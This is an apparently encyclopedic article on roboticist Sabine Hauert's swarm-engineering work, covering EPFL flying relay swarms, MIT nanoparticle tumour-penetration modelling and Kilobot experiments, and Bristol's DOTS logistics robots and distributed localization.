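# Sabine Hauert: career and work in swarm engineering

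## Education and flying robot swarms at EPFL, 2001 to 2011

Sabine Hauert is a roboticist who designs swarms, large groups of robots or particles that act together without a central controller. She is Professor of Swarm Engineering at the University of Bristol in the UK. Her work ranges from nanorobots for cancer treatment to larger robots for environmental monitoring or logistics, according to her profile, *Sabine Hauert*, on Robohub, a robotics news site she helped to found. Before Bristol, she worked on cancer nanoparticles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and before that on flying robots at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university where she earned all three of her degrees.

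### Robot swarms and the design problem

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through their own interactions, with no central controller. Each robot acts only on what it can sense or receive nearby. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) includes this condition in its definition. Swarms appeal to engineers because no single robot's failure stops the group, and an operator can add more robots without redesigning the system.

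The flock or chain that such a group forms is an emergent behaviour, meaning that it arises from interactions between the robots and is not programmed into any single one. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) treats emergent behaviour as one kind of collective behaviour, a category that also includes cooperation prescribed by a designer. Researchers disagree on these terms. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) give the example of a light show in which 400 drones draw a bird. Engineers tend to call it a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists object because of how the picture was produced. Like the biologists, Vega and Nowzari define a swarm by the process behind the behaviour and not by the behaviour alone. Hauert's flying robots meet this stricter definition, since each one steers by its own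 sensors and its neighbours' radio messages.

Swarm engineering means designing the rules, bodies and communication of individuals so that the group performs a desired task. The term was new when Hauert entered the field. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini introduced it in *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2005) to describe a fusion of swarm intelligence with the methods engineers use to assure safety-critical systems. They concluded that many of the necessary tools did not yet exist. In *Swarm robotics* (2013), Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues still described the discipline as emerging.

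Much of the difficulty in designing a swarm is that its task is set for the group, such as finding a survivor or keeping a radio link open, but engineers can only program individual robots. They can easily simulate a set of rules to see what the group does, but there is no general procedure for deriving the rules from the wanted result, because every movement by one robot changes what its neighbours receive, and their reactions then change what it receives. In *Evolutionary Swarms of Flying Robots*, Floreano, Hauert and colleagues (2007) explained that they avoided writing the rules by hand because a small variation in individual behaviour can have large and hard-to-predict effects on the swarm. IRIDIA, a swarm-robotics laboratory in Brussels, calls the hand design of swarms "more of an art than a science" in a draft encyclopedia article, and Kraus and Kuckling still count it among the field's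 key challenges in 2026.

### Education

Hauert studied computer science at EPFL from 2001 and finished her bachelor's degree in 2004. She then spent an exchange year at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on a scholarship. Her CV, Hauert Lab's *Sabine Hauert*, lists a research project there with the computer scientist Manuela Veloso on AIBO robots, Sony's robot dogs, in preparation for the robot soccer competition RoboCup. Hauert worked on odometry, a robot's estimate of its position from its own movements. She was a member of the Carnegie Mellon team that won the RoboCup US Open in 2005.

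Back in Lausanne, she completed her master's degree in 2006 with a project for Dario Floreano and Jean-Christophe Zufferey at the Laboratory of Intelligent Systems. The project was a preliminary study of swarm behaviours for flying robots that have no positioning information, and it grew into a doctorate under the same supervisors. According to her author profile in The Conversation, her passion for swarm engineering began when she started the doctorate in 2006. Her thesis, on evolving communication-based strategies for swarms of aerial robots, is dated 2010, but her CV lists the PhD as ending in 2011. By 2010, the robotics podcast she had started as a student had reached its 65th episode, Robohub's *Dependable swarms with Alan Winfield* (2010). Winfield was one of the three people who had introduced the term swarm engineering.

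### A radio relay made of small aircraft

Hauert's doctoral project aimed to provide a communication relay for disaster areas. Its name, SMAVNET, stands for a network made by a swarm of micro air vehicles (MAVs), which are small, light flying robots. At a flood or a collapsed district, rescuers would set up a base with a short-range radio and launch the aircraft by hand, one after another. The aircraft would then find another rescuer or a victim with a radio and relay messages between that user and the base for as long as needed. In the scenario that the EPFL group simulated, each radio reached about 100 m and the user could be up to 550 m from the base, so the farthest link needed at least five aircraft in a line.

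The aircraft had fixed wings, so they could not hover and would stall if they flew too slowly. One that had to hold its place in the chain could only circle. They carried no GPS receiver or camera. *Communication-based Swarming for Flying Robots*, a 2010 workshop paper on the project, explains that GPS and cameras depend on the surroundings, that lasers and radars are heavy and expensive, and that the group wanted robots that were cheap, robust and easy to transport. Floreano and colleagues also wanted a swarm that could work at night.

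That left a compass, speed and altitude sensors, and the radio. Each aircraft could count network hops, the number of radio links on the shortest path to the base or to the user. An aircraft that reaches the base through one other aircraft, for example, is two hops away. The controllers used hop counts as a rough substitute for distance, so the aircraft did not need to measure position.

### Evolving a controller and taking it apart

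Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano (2009), in *Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots*, set out a method for designing controllers, the programs that turn what a robot senses or receives into its next movement. The method has four stages: evolve a controller, analyse the behaviour it produces, write a new controller by hand from that analysis, and tune the new one for each job.

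In artificial evolution, a computer repeatedly tests many controllers in simulation, keeps those that score best and varies them to make the next generation. The group evolved a small neural network with three inputs: the aircraft's compass heading, its hop count to the base and its hop count to the user. If an aircraft had no connection to the base or the user, that hop count was set to 20, the number of aircraft in the swarm. The network had four hidden neurons and one output, the turn rate. Speed and altitude stayed constant.

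All 20 aircraft carried the same network, and the genetic algorithm adjusted its weights to improve the quality of the connection between base and user over time. It scored the swarm as a whole, which favours cooperation over individual performance, and it did not prescribe a strategy. According to Kraus and Kuckling, scoring only outcomes may give too little guidance early in the search, but also specifying the method encourages solutions that score well without doing the task. At EPFL, scoring the outcome was enough. The best swarms formed a tight chain that grew with every launch. Once all 20 aircraft were in the air, the chain swept from west to east along the edge of the base's radio range until it reached the user, and then every aircraft circled on the spot.

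The evolved network had a practical defect, however. Evolved controllers often fail when the scenario changes even slightly, and a rescue team cannot wait for a computer to evolve a new one. So Hauert and her supervisors studied the flight paths and extracted five behaviours from them:

1. Every aircraft turns continuously in the same direction and varies the tightness of the turn with its heading, so that its loops drift in a chosen direction.
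2. An aircraft with a connection to the base, direct or through others, drifts away from the base.
3. An aircraft that has lost the base drifts back towards it.
4. The average turn rate differs between connected and disconnected aircraft.
5. An aircraft with a connection to both the base and the user circles as tightly as it can.

The aircraft build the chain by drifting outward until they lose contact and homeward until they regain it, which keeps them near the limit of the network. The sweep comes from the difference in turn rates between the outward and homeward loops, which leaves an aircraft at the edge a little to one side after each cycle. If the loops matched, it would fly back and forth over the same ground. The sweep is a clear case of emergent behaviour because the controller contains no instruction to sweep.

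The hand-written controller reproduces all five behaviours with a handful of turn radii. While an aircraft is connected to the base and still searching, it turns with a small radius r1 when its nose points away from the search direction and with a larger radius r2 when its nose points towards it. A second pair of radii, r3 and r4, does the same for the way home. Each outward loop therefore consists of a wide half-circle forwards and a tight half-circle back. The aircraft gains 2(r2 − r1) in the search direction while it flies a path of length π(r1 + r2). At flying speed v, its average advance speed is

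v′ = 2v(r2 − r1) / (π(r1 + r2))

For a search area of 500 m by 500 m, the group used a flight speed of v = 10 m/s, with r1 = 16 m and r2 = 25 m. Each loop is then about 129 m long and takes the aircraft 18 m outwards, so its outward speed v′ is about 1.4 m/s, or walking pace.

That number determines how far the chain reaches. With a launch every 15 seconds on average, the first aircraft leaves 285 seconds (19 intervals) before the twentieth. At 1.4 m/s, this puts it about 398 m ahead, and the base's 100 m radio range brings the total to 498 m, almost exactly the intended depth. Twenty radios in a perfect line could span 2 km, so launch timing sets the limit here rather than radio range. The same arithmetic explains the other settings in the paper. For a depth of 250 m, the group's procedure selected nearly equal radii of 11 and 13 m, which slow the advance to about 0.5 m/s. For 750 m, it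 selected 10 and 21 m, which raise the advance to about 2.3 m/s.

Tuning was correspondingly quick and did not require a new evolutionary run. The radii had to be whole numbers of metres between 10 m, the aircraft's minimum, and 25 m, a quarter of the radio range. A computer could run all 14,400 permitted combinations of the four radii through the geometric formulas and keep the one whose predicted coverage was closest to the desired area.

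### What the simulations showed

Hauert and her supervisors tested the hand-written controller in a slightly different scenario from the one used for evolution. Rescuers drive in along a straight road, dropping a radio beacon every 50 m, so the base becomes a line. They launch the 20 aircraft from the western end of this line. The evolved chain had swung round the base like the hand of a clock. In the simpler hand-written version, the chain moved sideways along the road and swept a rectangle.

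The simulator modelled wireless transmission, radio propagation, and noise in the sensors and steering. The group first ran 100 deployments for each of five area sizes with no user present, and the swarms covered the areas that the formulas had predicted. They then ran 100 half-hour trials with one user placed at random in the 500 m by 500 m area. Hauert and colleagues report that the swarm found every user and maintained the link, with interruptions, until the end of every trial. The base sent one data packet a second, and the median probability that the user received it was 81%. Most losses occurred because the search strategy depends on aircraft flying at the very edge of the base's range, where noise easily breaks a connection.

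A reception rate of 81% is usable for data that the base can send again, and finding every user is a strong result for aircraft that never measure their position. But the scenario was favorable, with one stationary user and the rough direction of the search preset in the controller. Wind strongly affects a light aircraft that advances over the ground at 1.4 m/s, and the group was still studying it separately. In 2009, the group was also still working on putting the controllers on real aircraft.

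The group drew rules from army ants as well as from evolution. The 2010 workshop paper describes controllers modelled on the ants, whose pheromone trails form, persist while ants use them, and then evaporate. The group applied the same principles to setting up, maintaining and withdrawing a communication network.

### Flocking outdoors

By 2011 the group had aircraft that could fly as a swarm, and it first tried them on Reynolds flocking, a simpler task than the relay. In Reynolds flocking, each member of a group aligns with its neighbours, stays close to them and avoids crowding them. Craig Reynolds published these three rules in 1987 for computer graphics. Researchers had studied flocking at length with simulated particles and wheeled robots that could stop or turn on the spot, usually with radios that covered the whole room. In *Reynolds flocking in reality with fixed-wing robots* (2011),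 Hauert, Leven and colleagues examined what happens to flocking when the robots cannot stop or turn on the spot and their radios have limited range.

Each aircraft was a foam flying wing with an 80 cm wingspan. It weighed 420 g and flew at 12 m/s, light and slow enough to do little damage in a crash, and it carried a small Linux computer and an ordinary WiFi dongle. Unlike the relay design, these robots used GPS. Every aircraft broadcast its position and heading, because a robot needs to know where its neighbours are to move towards their centre or away from one that is too near. One operator could run the whole swarm. The ground station sent commands such as "swarm" or "land", but the onboard computers made the steering decisions, and the swarm would have kept flying and landed safely with the station switched off.

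The controller added four vectors to get a desired heading, and turned the aircraft towards it at a rate proportional to the error:

- Alignment, the average velocity of the neighbours within radio range, had a weight of 1.
- Cohesion, which points to the neighbours' centre of mass, also had a weight of 1.
- Separation, which points away from neighbours and counts the nearest ones most, had a weight of 1.2. Smaller weights did not give stable formations.
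- Migration, an addition to Reynolds's three rules, pulled each aircraft towards a fixed point so that the flock did not fly away. Its strength was the distance to that point divided by 500 m, so it outweighed alignment or cohesion only beyond 500 m.

The group first simulated flocking, with ten 15-minute runs for each combination of radio range (up to 300 m) and maximum turn rate (up to 1 radian per second). Flocking was excellent when both were at their highest and failed when the range was under 80 m and the turn rate was near 0.1 rad/s, with a gradual change in between. The group then chose three settings to test in real flights. Over the last minute of flight, they measured the standard deviation of headings across the flock and how fast the distances between aircraft changed.

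| Radio range | Maximum turn rate | Robots | Result | Heading deviation | Change in distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.7 rad/s | 9 | one coherent flock | 0.197 rad (11°) | 2 m/s |
| 300 m | 0.1 rad/s | 7 | no single flock | 0.80 rad (46°) | 6.21 m/s |
| 50 m | 0.7 rad/s | 10 | several small flocks | 0.85 rad (49°) | 6.55 m/s |

Simulated robots that could not turn or could not communicate had a heading deviation of about 1.1 rad, so the two failed flights were fairly close to having no coordination.

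At 12 m/s, an aircraft turning at 0.7 rad/s flies a circle with a radius of 17 m, while one turning at 0.1 rad/s flies a circle with a radius of 120 m. Aircraft with the low turn rate could receive their neighbours' signals but could not turn in time to join them. In practice they often turned even more slowly than this limit, and they strayed farther from the migration point than the simulated aircraft. With the short radio range of 50 m, aircraft lose contact before they can respond. Two that pass in opposite directions separate at 24 m/s and are out of range in about two seconds, while a half-turn at 0.7 rad/s takes four and a half. Each aircraft therefore ends up flocking with whichever few happen to be close.

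One flight per setting is weak evidence, and the number of aircraft varied between flights. The result is more convincing because all three flights came close to the simulator's predictions, which ranged widely from good to bad. That agreement gives some support to the group's advice to use the shortest radio range that still produces a coherent flock, since long ranges flood a large swarm with messages. The group suggested 150 m with 0.7 rad/s, and in preliminary simulations flocks of up to 100 robots stayed together at those values.

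For safety, Hauert and colleagues flew each aircraft at its own altitude, 10 m from the next, and the flocking took place only in the horizontal plane. Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013), in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, objected that this left no true repulsion between the robots, and counted the work as applying only two of Reynolds's three rules. That count is a little harsh, because the controller included a separation vector and gave it the largest weight of the three. But they were right about repulsion in the sense that matters to an aircraft designer. If the separation rule had failed, two aircraft would have passed harmlessly one above the other, so the flights give no evidence that the rule could have prevented a collision. Virágh and colleagues made short-range repulsion a central term of their own algorithm and flew it on quadcopters, which can stop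 in mid-air. The objection does not affect the finding about radio range and turn rate, which concerns whether fixed-wing robots can stay together at all, because aircraft at different heights lose contact with one another just as easily.

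## Cancer nanoparticles as swarms at MIT, 2011 to 2014

After her doctorate, Hauert joined the laboratory of Sangeeta Bhatia, a bioengineer at MIT's Koch Institute for Integrative Cancer Research. According to her biography in The Conversation, she went as a Cross-Disciplinary Fellow of the Human Frontier Science Program, an international funder of life-science research. The goal, according to a Royal Academy of Engineering career profile (2020), was to use ideas from swarm robotics to make cancer nanoparticles work together.

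These particles are about 5 to 500 nanometres across. At that size they mostly stay inside healthy blood vessels but leak out through the large pores of tumour vessels, so they collect in tumours. A targeted nanoparticle also has a coating that binds to receptors, which are surface molecules that some tumour cells have in unusually large numbers. The cell can then engulf the particle and the drug inside it.

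Hauert explained the connection to robots in a September 2013 Robohub post, *Crowdsourcing new strategies for cancer treatment*. A nanoparticle moves, senses and acts, but it has no computer. Its size, material, coating and cargo determine what it does, so changing its behaviour requires building a different particle. Trillions of particles interact with millions of cells in a tumour, and Hauert called predicting the result "guess work at best". She had worked on the same design problem at EPFL, but with robots that could be reprogrammed.

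### The 40-fold result in mice

Bhatia's laboratory had already developed particles that cooperate. In a mouse study published in June 2011, led by Geoffrey von Maltzahn with Bhatia as senior author, the researchers used two waves of particles. The first collected in the tumour and triggered blood clotting there. The second carried the cancer drug doxorubicin and had a coating that binds to fibrin, the protein that forms clots. Scientific American's *Learning from Insect Swarms* describes a version in which the first wave consisted of gold nanorods, which the researchers heated with a near-infrared laser until the heat damaged the tumour's vessels. The particles "communicated" only in that the first kind changed the tissue and the second responded to the change.

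According to MIT News, one such system delivered 40 times more doxorubicin to tumours in mice than particles that did not communicate. The treatment also had a stronger effect on the tumours. Accounts of Hauert's work often repeat the 40-fold figure, but she was not part of the study, and in her own post she credited the result to her colleagues. The study included no patients, and researchers had yet to establish that deliberately causing clots would be safe in people.

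### Why targeted particles stop too early

Hauert's own main result from MIT concerns how nanoparticles move through a tumour after leaving the blood vessel. The pressure inside a tumour is high and uniform, so no flow carries the particles onward and they spread slowly, by diffusion. If they bind strongly, they attach to the first tumour cells they meet. Cells near the vessel then take up far more drug than is needed to kill them, and cells deeper in the tissue survive. Researchers had already observed this effect, called a binding-site barrier, in experiments with antibodies and nanoparticles. In *A computational framework for identifying design guidelines* (2013), Hauert, Berman and colleagues looked for particle designs that avoid it.

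They simulated a row of 20 tumour cells, each 10 μm wide, that runs 200 μm into the tissue from a vessel. Each cell had a million receptors, and each particle carried 10,000 molecules of doxorubicin. The drug kills about 90% of cells at a concentration of 10 μM, which in a cell of this size means about 6 million molecules, or 600 particles. The treatment succeeded if every cell took in at least 600 particles within 48 hours.

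If the particles spread evenly, an injected dose of 3.3 mg of drug per kilogram of mouse would be enough, even though only 1% of it reaches the tumour. The group used ten times as much, 33 mg/kg, which put about 120,000 particles into the simulated row over 24 hours. The usual human doses are lower, equivalent to between 6.6 and 25 mg/kg in a mouse.

A free particle in the model diffuses until it attaches to a receptor, and then it either detaches or enters the cell for good. For free particles F, free receptors R, attached pairs C and engulfed particles I, at distance x from the vessel, this gives

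∂F/∂t = D ∂²F/∂x² − ka·F·R + kd·C

∂C/∂t = ka·F·R − (kd + ki)·C

∂I/∂t = ki·C

D is the diffusion coefficient, and ka, kd and ki are the rates of attachment, detachment and uptake. A smaller ratio KD = kd/ka means stronger binding. The group varied D from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ cm²/s and KD from 0.0001 to 100 nM, ranges based on published particles.

With these rates, an attached particle detaches after about three hours on average, while uptake takes about 28 hours, so most particles detach many times before a cell engulfs them. How far they travel depends on how soon they attach again. At the strongest binding in the study, a loose particle binds to another receptor in under a millisecond and barely moves. At the weakest, this takes about ten minutes, long enough for a particle with D = 10⁻⁸ cm²/s to diffuse past three or four cells.

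Most of the simulated designs failed to kill all 20 cells. Strongly binding particles stayed near the vessel however fast they diffused, and slow particles did not reach the far end in lethal numbers. Fast particles with weak binding succeeded, but when binding was too weak, with a KD in the micromolar range, too few particles accumulated to kill the cells. Hauert and colleagues then tested the usual remedy of injecting more particles until the first cells are saturated. For several designs, this took 400 times the dose, or about 13 g of doxorubicin per kilogram of mouse, while doses of up to 55 mg/kg are known to make mice lose weight.

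### Delayed binding

The group proposed delaying binding without changing its strength. A shield would cover the coating while the particle diffuses, then come off with time or in response to a trigger such as light, heat or a magnetic field. In the model, ka is zero until the delay ends and then returns to its full value. The group searched for the shortest delay that allowed the original dose of 33 mg/kg to kill all 20 cells, whatever the binding strength. The middle column below is a rough estimate from the formula L²/2D, where L is the 200 μm depth.

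| Diffusion coefficient (cm²/s) | Typical time to diffuse 200 μm | Shortest sufficient delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 minutes | 3 h |
| 10⁻⁷ | 33 minutes | 3 h 20 min |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 hours | 4 h 55 min |
| 10⁻⁹ | 56 hours | 17 h 15 min |

The fastest particles can cross the tissue in three minutes, but they need three hours because they enter it gradually. Once binding begins, strongly binding particles that enter later stick near the vessel, so the deep cells depend on the particles already in the tissue. After three hours an eighth of the 120,000 have entered, or about 750 per cell. Roughly 80% of those will be inside a cell by hour 48, which is almost exactly the lethal 600 per cell. The slowest particles are limited by distance. A typical one has moved only about 110 μm after 17 hours, but with a tenfold dose enough of them have gone farther.

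A delay of 17 hours 15 minutes therefore worked for every design in the study, so it can serve as a general guideline rather than a setting tuned for each particle. It also worked when the group tested fewer receptors, receptors that cells do not reuse, ten times more of the dose reaching the tumour, immediate arrival, or a tenth of the drug per particle. It worked less well when particles released only 30% of their drug within 48 hours. Fast particles still killed every cell, but the slowest killed only half. If the delay is too long, small unbound particles can drift to the edge of the tumour and wash out. The group estimated that the fastest would take about 34 hours to reach the edge.

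A second guideline was to make the shield respond to the particle's location. The group simulated particles that lose their shields when they meet a substance that becomes more common farther from the vessel, as acidity or certain enzymes might. More of these particles ended up in deep cells than in cells near the vessel, the reverse of the normal pattern.

All of these results come from two computer models, one that follows average concentrations and one that simulates random events among whole numbers of particles. The two agreed closely, which shows that averaging introduced little error. Their agreement is weak evidence about real tumours, since both models use the same straight row of cells, the same rates and the same definition of a lethal dose. Better evidence for feasibility comes from the particles with removable shields that bioengineers had already made. One type exposed most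 of its coating within 24 hours in tumour conditions and penetrated tumours better as a result. Most of those designs were meant to keep particles out of healthy tissue. Hauert and her co-authors suggested using them to control how deeply particles penetrate, but did not build or test a particle for that purpose in this study.

### Kilobots as particles and cells

The next test used Kilobots, simple robots 33 mm wide that Michael Rubenstein developed in Radhika Nagpal's laboratory at Harvard for experiments with up to about a thousand robots. In *Insights from Swarm-Robotic Experiments on the Penetration of Targeted Nanoparticles into Tumors*, Hauert, Rubenstein and colleagues used more than 100 of them. Some represented tumour cells and stood still, showing a red light. The others represented nanoparticles and showed green lights. They started along one wall, the "vessel", and wandered at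 random. When a particle robot received a cell robot's wireless message, it could bind by stopping where it was. It could then come loose again or turn purple and stay for good, as if the cell had engulfed it. Bhatia, Nagpal and colleagues explained in *In Robotico Model of Nanoparticle Tissue Penetration, Image B* that they used robots because real nanoparticles are difficult to see.

The group compared three programs in runs of up to four minutes. The robots piled up at the first cells when the probability of binding was high, but reached every cell when it was lower. They also reached every cell when binding was switched off until they had spread out and then restored to the high level.

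Those results were expected, because the robots were following the rules of the simulation. But at least four weakly binding robots came within range of one deep cell, and only one bound to it, after a collision had kept it nearby for longer. From this, the bioengineers realised that weak binding helps particles reach deep cells but makes it hard for them to stay. They returned to the simulator with realistic values and found that weakly binding particles (KD = 100 nM) needed a dose of at least 19.7 mg/kg to kill all 20 cells. That was nearly three times the dose for particles with delayed binding, so the delayed dose was around 7 mg/kg, near the bottom of the normal clinical range.

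The evidence for the lower dose comes from the second simulation, which the robot experiment prompted. One cell in a four-minute run is only anecdotal evidence, and the collision that let one robot bind was specific to robots on a table. The arena was flat and had no fluid or pressure, the programmers chose the binding probabilities, and the numbers do not scale to tissue, as Hauert and colleagues acknowledged. The Kilobots can show that a strategy works despite noise, collisions and imperfect movement, and they let a bioengineer watch the whole process instead of inferring it from still images of tumour slices.

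### NanoDoc

Delayed binding is one of a very large number of possible designs. At EPFL Hauert had used artificial evolution to search for controllers, but she thought tumour problems differed too much for a computer to design the particles automatically. So in September 2013 the laboratory released NanoDoc, an online game in which anyone could try designing them. She modelled it on FoldIt, a game in which players work out how proteins fold.

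Players chose the particles' size, number, coating and drug dose, according to the news story *Gamers unleash swarms of nanoparticles on tumours* (2014). They could also combine several kinds, for example one that finds the tumour and another that brings the drug. The simulator then showed how the particles moved and bound in a virtual piece of tumour, and the player could adjust the design and run it again. Beginners first worked through problems that experts had already solved, earning a small diploma at each step, Emily Lewis writes in *Playing Games for the Cure*. They could then attempt unsolved challenges set by bioengineers, and the game scored their solutions.

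In one of Hauert's examples, simulated particles had to find a single rare cell, perhaps one with a mutation that makes it resistant to treatment. They marked paths from the vessels to the cell, much as ants lay trails, a principle she had already used for the flying robots.

Two weeks after the launch, Hauert (2013) reported in *Gamers design swarms of nanoparticles for cancer research* that the game had drawn 10,000 visitors and 1,750 players, who had run more than 40,000 simulations, or about 23 each. These figures show a lot of interest for a nanomedicine simulator, but not whether anyone found a good treatment. The plan was to test the best designs with Kilobots and on tissue chips, small devices in which particles leak from an artificial vessel into a chamber of tumour cells. The Kilobot paper still listed connecting the game to robots as future work, and there appears to be no published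 laboratory test of a player's design.

In a master's thesis that Hauert co-supervised, *Simulating self-assembly of nanoparticles in tumor environments*, Nachum (2014) added particles that join together and separate to the simulator, and used them to reproduce published laboratory experiments. Nachum then gave players a challenge that used self-assembly to collect more of an imaging agent in a tumour.

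Hauert and Bhatia's 2014 review, *Mechanisms of cooperation in cancer nanomedicine*, highlights two examples of cooperation in its abstract. One is self-assembly, in which particles might assemble and disassemble to travel through the body more easily. The other is communication, in which particles signal a tumour's location, as in the 2011 mouse study. They argued for treating the particles, the tumour and their interactions as one system, an approach they called systems nanotechnology. They thought the hard part was discovering which particle designs produce the desired group behaviour, and they expected progress to depend on new materials and a deeper understanding of biology as well as on computation.

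## The Bristol laboratory: robot swarms for practical use, 2014 to 2026

Hauert moved from MIT to the University of Bristol as a Lecturer in 2014. She became Senior Lecturer in 2019 and Reader, the rank below professor, in 2020. By May 2026 she was Professor of Swarm Engineering. Her post is in the School of Engineering Mathematics and Technology, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Sabine Hauert*. She also works with the university's life scientists and at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which Bristol runs jointly with the University of the West of England. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, Hauert (2026) puts her team at 20 researchers.

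At Bristol, Hauert's group built robots with far more sensing and computing power than the EPFL relay aircraft, which carried very few sensors, or the MIT particles, which had no computer. The group chose jobs for them that small businesses and public services might want done.

### Moving goods without a map

Large automated warehouses usually depend on sophisticated robots, purpose-built infrastructure and a central planner. *DOTS* (Jones, Milner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system meant for places that cannot afford these, such as small shops, food banks and pop-up distribution centres. The group built 20 DOTS (Distributed Organisation and Transport Systems) robots, each 25 cm wide and able to lift 2 kg, drive at up to 2 m/s and work for about six hours. Each robot has four cameras facing outwards, a fifth facing up, and 16 laser sensors that measure the distance to obstacles. Cheap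 phone cameras and drone motors kept the cost to about £1,000 per robot. The drive for one wheel cost £57 instead of £353.

The goods sit on carriers, square trays on legs that a robot can drive underneath. Every robot runs the same program:

1. It drives in a straight line until it senses an obstacle, then picks a new direction. Outside the search area, about nine choices in ten point towards it. Inside, the choice is almost random.
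2. When a camera recognises the marker on the side of a carrier, from about a metre away, the robot lines up and drives underneath. The upward camera reads a pattern on the underside so that the robot can centre itself, and then it raises its lifting platform.
3. It heads roughly towards the drop-off area, avoiding obstacles, and lowers the carrier there.

If a step fails, the robot goes back to searching. It has no global map, only a local map of the obstacles around it. Readings fade from this map within seconds, so false ones disappear, while walls remain because the lasers keep detecting them.

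Jones and colleagues tested five robots with five carriers in an arena 5 m square. The swarm retrieved every carrier in all five runs, taking between 99 and 327 seconds, with an average of 178. They calculated that the job would take 26 seconds if each robot drove straight to its own carrier and back, so searching at random made it about seven times slower. That may be acceptable in a food bank's stockroom, where saving on set-up matters more than speed. The test still relied on some infrastructure. The robots needed a compass direction and had to know which area they were in, and they worked out both from twelve markers at known places on the walls. The group suggested that a magnetic compass and Bluetooth beacons could replace the markers.

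A year earlier, Hauert had led a competition, themed on food-parcel distribution, in which seven teams wrote programs for simulated DOTS robots. The programs had to cope with obstacles and lost robots, and in some rounds the robots had to fetch carriers in a set order. Three doctoral students from IRIDIA in Brussels won, according to Robohub's *Simulations, real robots, and bloopers from the DOTS competition* (2021). Simon Jones, the robots' designer, also ran a basic program on the real robots. Most of the behaviour carried over from simulation, but he had to slow the robots down because motion blurred their camera images.

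### A shared estimate of position

Robots searching at random will eventually find a carrier, but a cloakroom user wants a particular coat. To fetch it, the robots need to remember where things are and tell one another, which requires a common set of coordinates. Each robot can estimate how far it has driven since it started, but the errors add up, and no other robot knows where it started. In *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms*, Jones and Hauert (2024) found a way for robots to agree on coordinates using only local observations and messages.

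Each robot's first estimate places it at the centre of the swarm. Every half second it adds a new estimate of its position, linked to the previous one by its estimate of the distance driven, and it keeps the ten latest. When it senses another robot within half a metre, it measures that robot's relative position and links their position estimates. Ten times a second it picks a neighbour in range, exchanges messages about these links and adjusts its estimates. As the robots move around and meet others, their estimates of where the centre is converge.

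The calculation is called Gaussian belief propagation. Each message contains an estimated position μ and a precision Λ, which is one divided by the variance of the estimate. A robot combines the messages by weighting each position by its precision:

μ = (Λ₁μ₁ + Λ₂μ₂ + …) / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + …)

A robot might estimate its position along a line as 0 cm, with a standard deviation of 50 cm, and then receive a neighbour's message that places it at 40 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The neighbour's figure has 25 times the weight, so the robot moves its estimate to 38.5 cm. Each link that information crosses adds the variance of that link's measurement, so information from more distant parts of the swarm gets less weight. The method is exact if the links form no loops. Robots that meet repeatedly create loops, so Jones and Hauert had to test in simulation whether the method worked well enough.

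They modelled the robots on DOTS, with errors of 10% in measured speed and 2 cm in measured position, and ran 50 simulations for each setting. They counted the swarm as agreeing when the robots' centres were, on average, within 4 cm of their common mean. In a 25 m² arena, the swarm reached agreement in less than a minute. Each robot needed only a few hundred arithmetic operations and a few hundred bytes of messages per second, which a cheap microcontroller could handle.

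A robot cannot measure the swarm's disagreement, so Jones and Hauert use a waiting time to decide when it should rely on the coordinates. The robot notes how long it takes to meet half of the swarm and waits three times as long. In 95% of 2,886 simulations, the swarm had agreed by then. They had run 4,200 simulations, but left out those in which the robots did not fit into the arena or the swarm did not agree within 1,000 seconds. Leaving out the swarms that did not agree makes the result look somewhat better than it was, because the rule is meant to stop robots from relying on their coordinates in such swarms. The rule also requires each robot to know the size of the swarm.

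Once they had shared coordinates, 150 simulated robots could form a circle, a line or a wave in about 40 seconds by wandering until they were inside the shape and then slowing down. For logistics, each robot stored the last known position of every carrier and the time of the sighting. When two robots met, the more recent sighting replaced the older one. Jones and Hauert then compared two ways of searching for moving carriers. With ten carriers moving at an average of 1 cm/s, robots that headed for the carrier with the oldest sighting had errors 38% smaller than robots that wandered at random. The advantage shrank as the number of carriers grew, because the robots had begun to flock, which kept a few carriers closely monitored but left the rest unvisited. The flocking had not been programmed. It arose because when one robot set off, the information it passed back tended to send the robot behind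 it to the next carrier along.

The journal version, *Distributed spatial awareness for robot swarms* (2025), adds a demonstration on real robots with imperfect sensors. Other laboratories have also used the method. *Gaussian Processes for Modelling Spatial Fields with Robot Swarms* (Legarda Herranz, Francesca and Birattari, 2026) builds on it to let robots without a positioning system map how something, such as the movement of a crowd leaving a building, varies across a space.

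### Wildfires and living cells

From July 2022 to June 2024, Hauert was principal investigator at Bristol for "Protecting environments with UAV swarms", a project to develop a live demonstration of drone swarms. Her partners included the drone company Windracers, Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service, the University of Sheffield and the British Antarctic Survey. At Bristol, Georgios Tzoumas wrote a doctoral thesis on monitoring and fighting wildfires with swarms. In 2023 he and colleagues, including Hauert, published a method for detecting fires over large areas in which drones steer as if virtual forces pushed and pulled them, much like the flocking aircraft at EPFL. The laboratory also employed two researchers to work on how people would monitor and control the drones, which matters to a fire crew as much as a good search pattern. This question had largely not arisen with the EPFL relay, whose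 aircraft were left to operate on their own after launch.

The group's medical work has moved from simulating tumours to controlling living cells with light. Hauert Lab lists projects on steering groups of bacteria, the movement of microscopic swarms and wound healing. Experimenters can use light to influence cells during an experiment, whereas most of the MIT designs fixed a particle's behaviour when it was made. The nanoparticle work has also continued, with a thesis on testing particles in tumours-on-a-chip and a project by Matimba Swana on the ethics of the first human trials of nanoparticle swarms for cancer.

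### Safety, trust and governance

A DOTS program runs in simulation before it runs on real robots, and software checks the simulation for dangerous approach speeds and other signs of a likely collision. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that this cannot guarantee the safety of a general-purpose program and that "even defining safety for a swarm is an open question". For example, checking each robot's speed can prevent a crash but cannot detect that several robots, all driving safely, have together blocked a fire exit.

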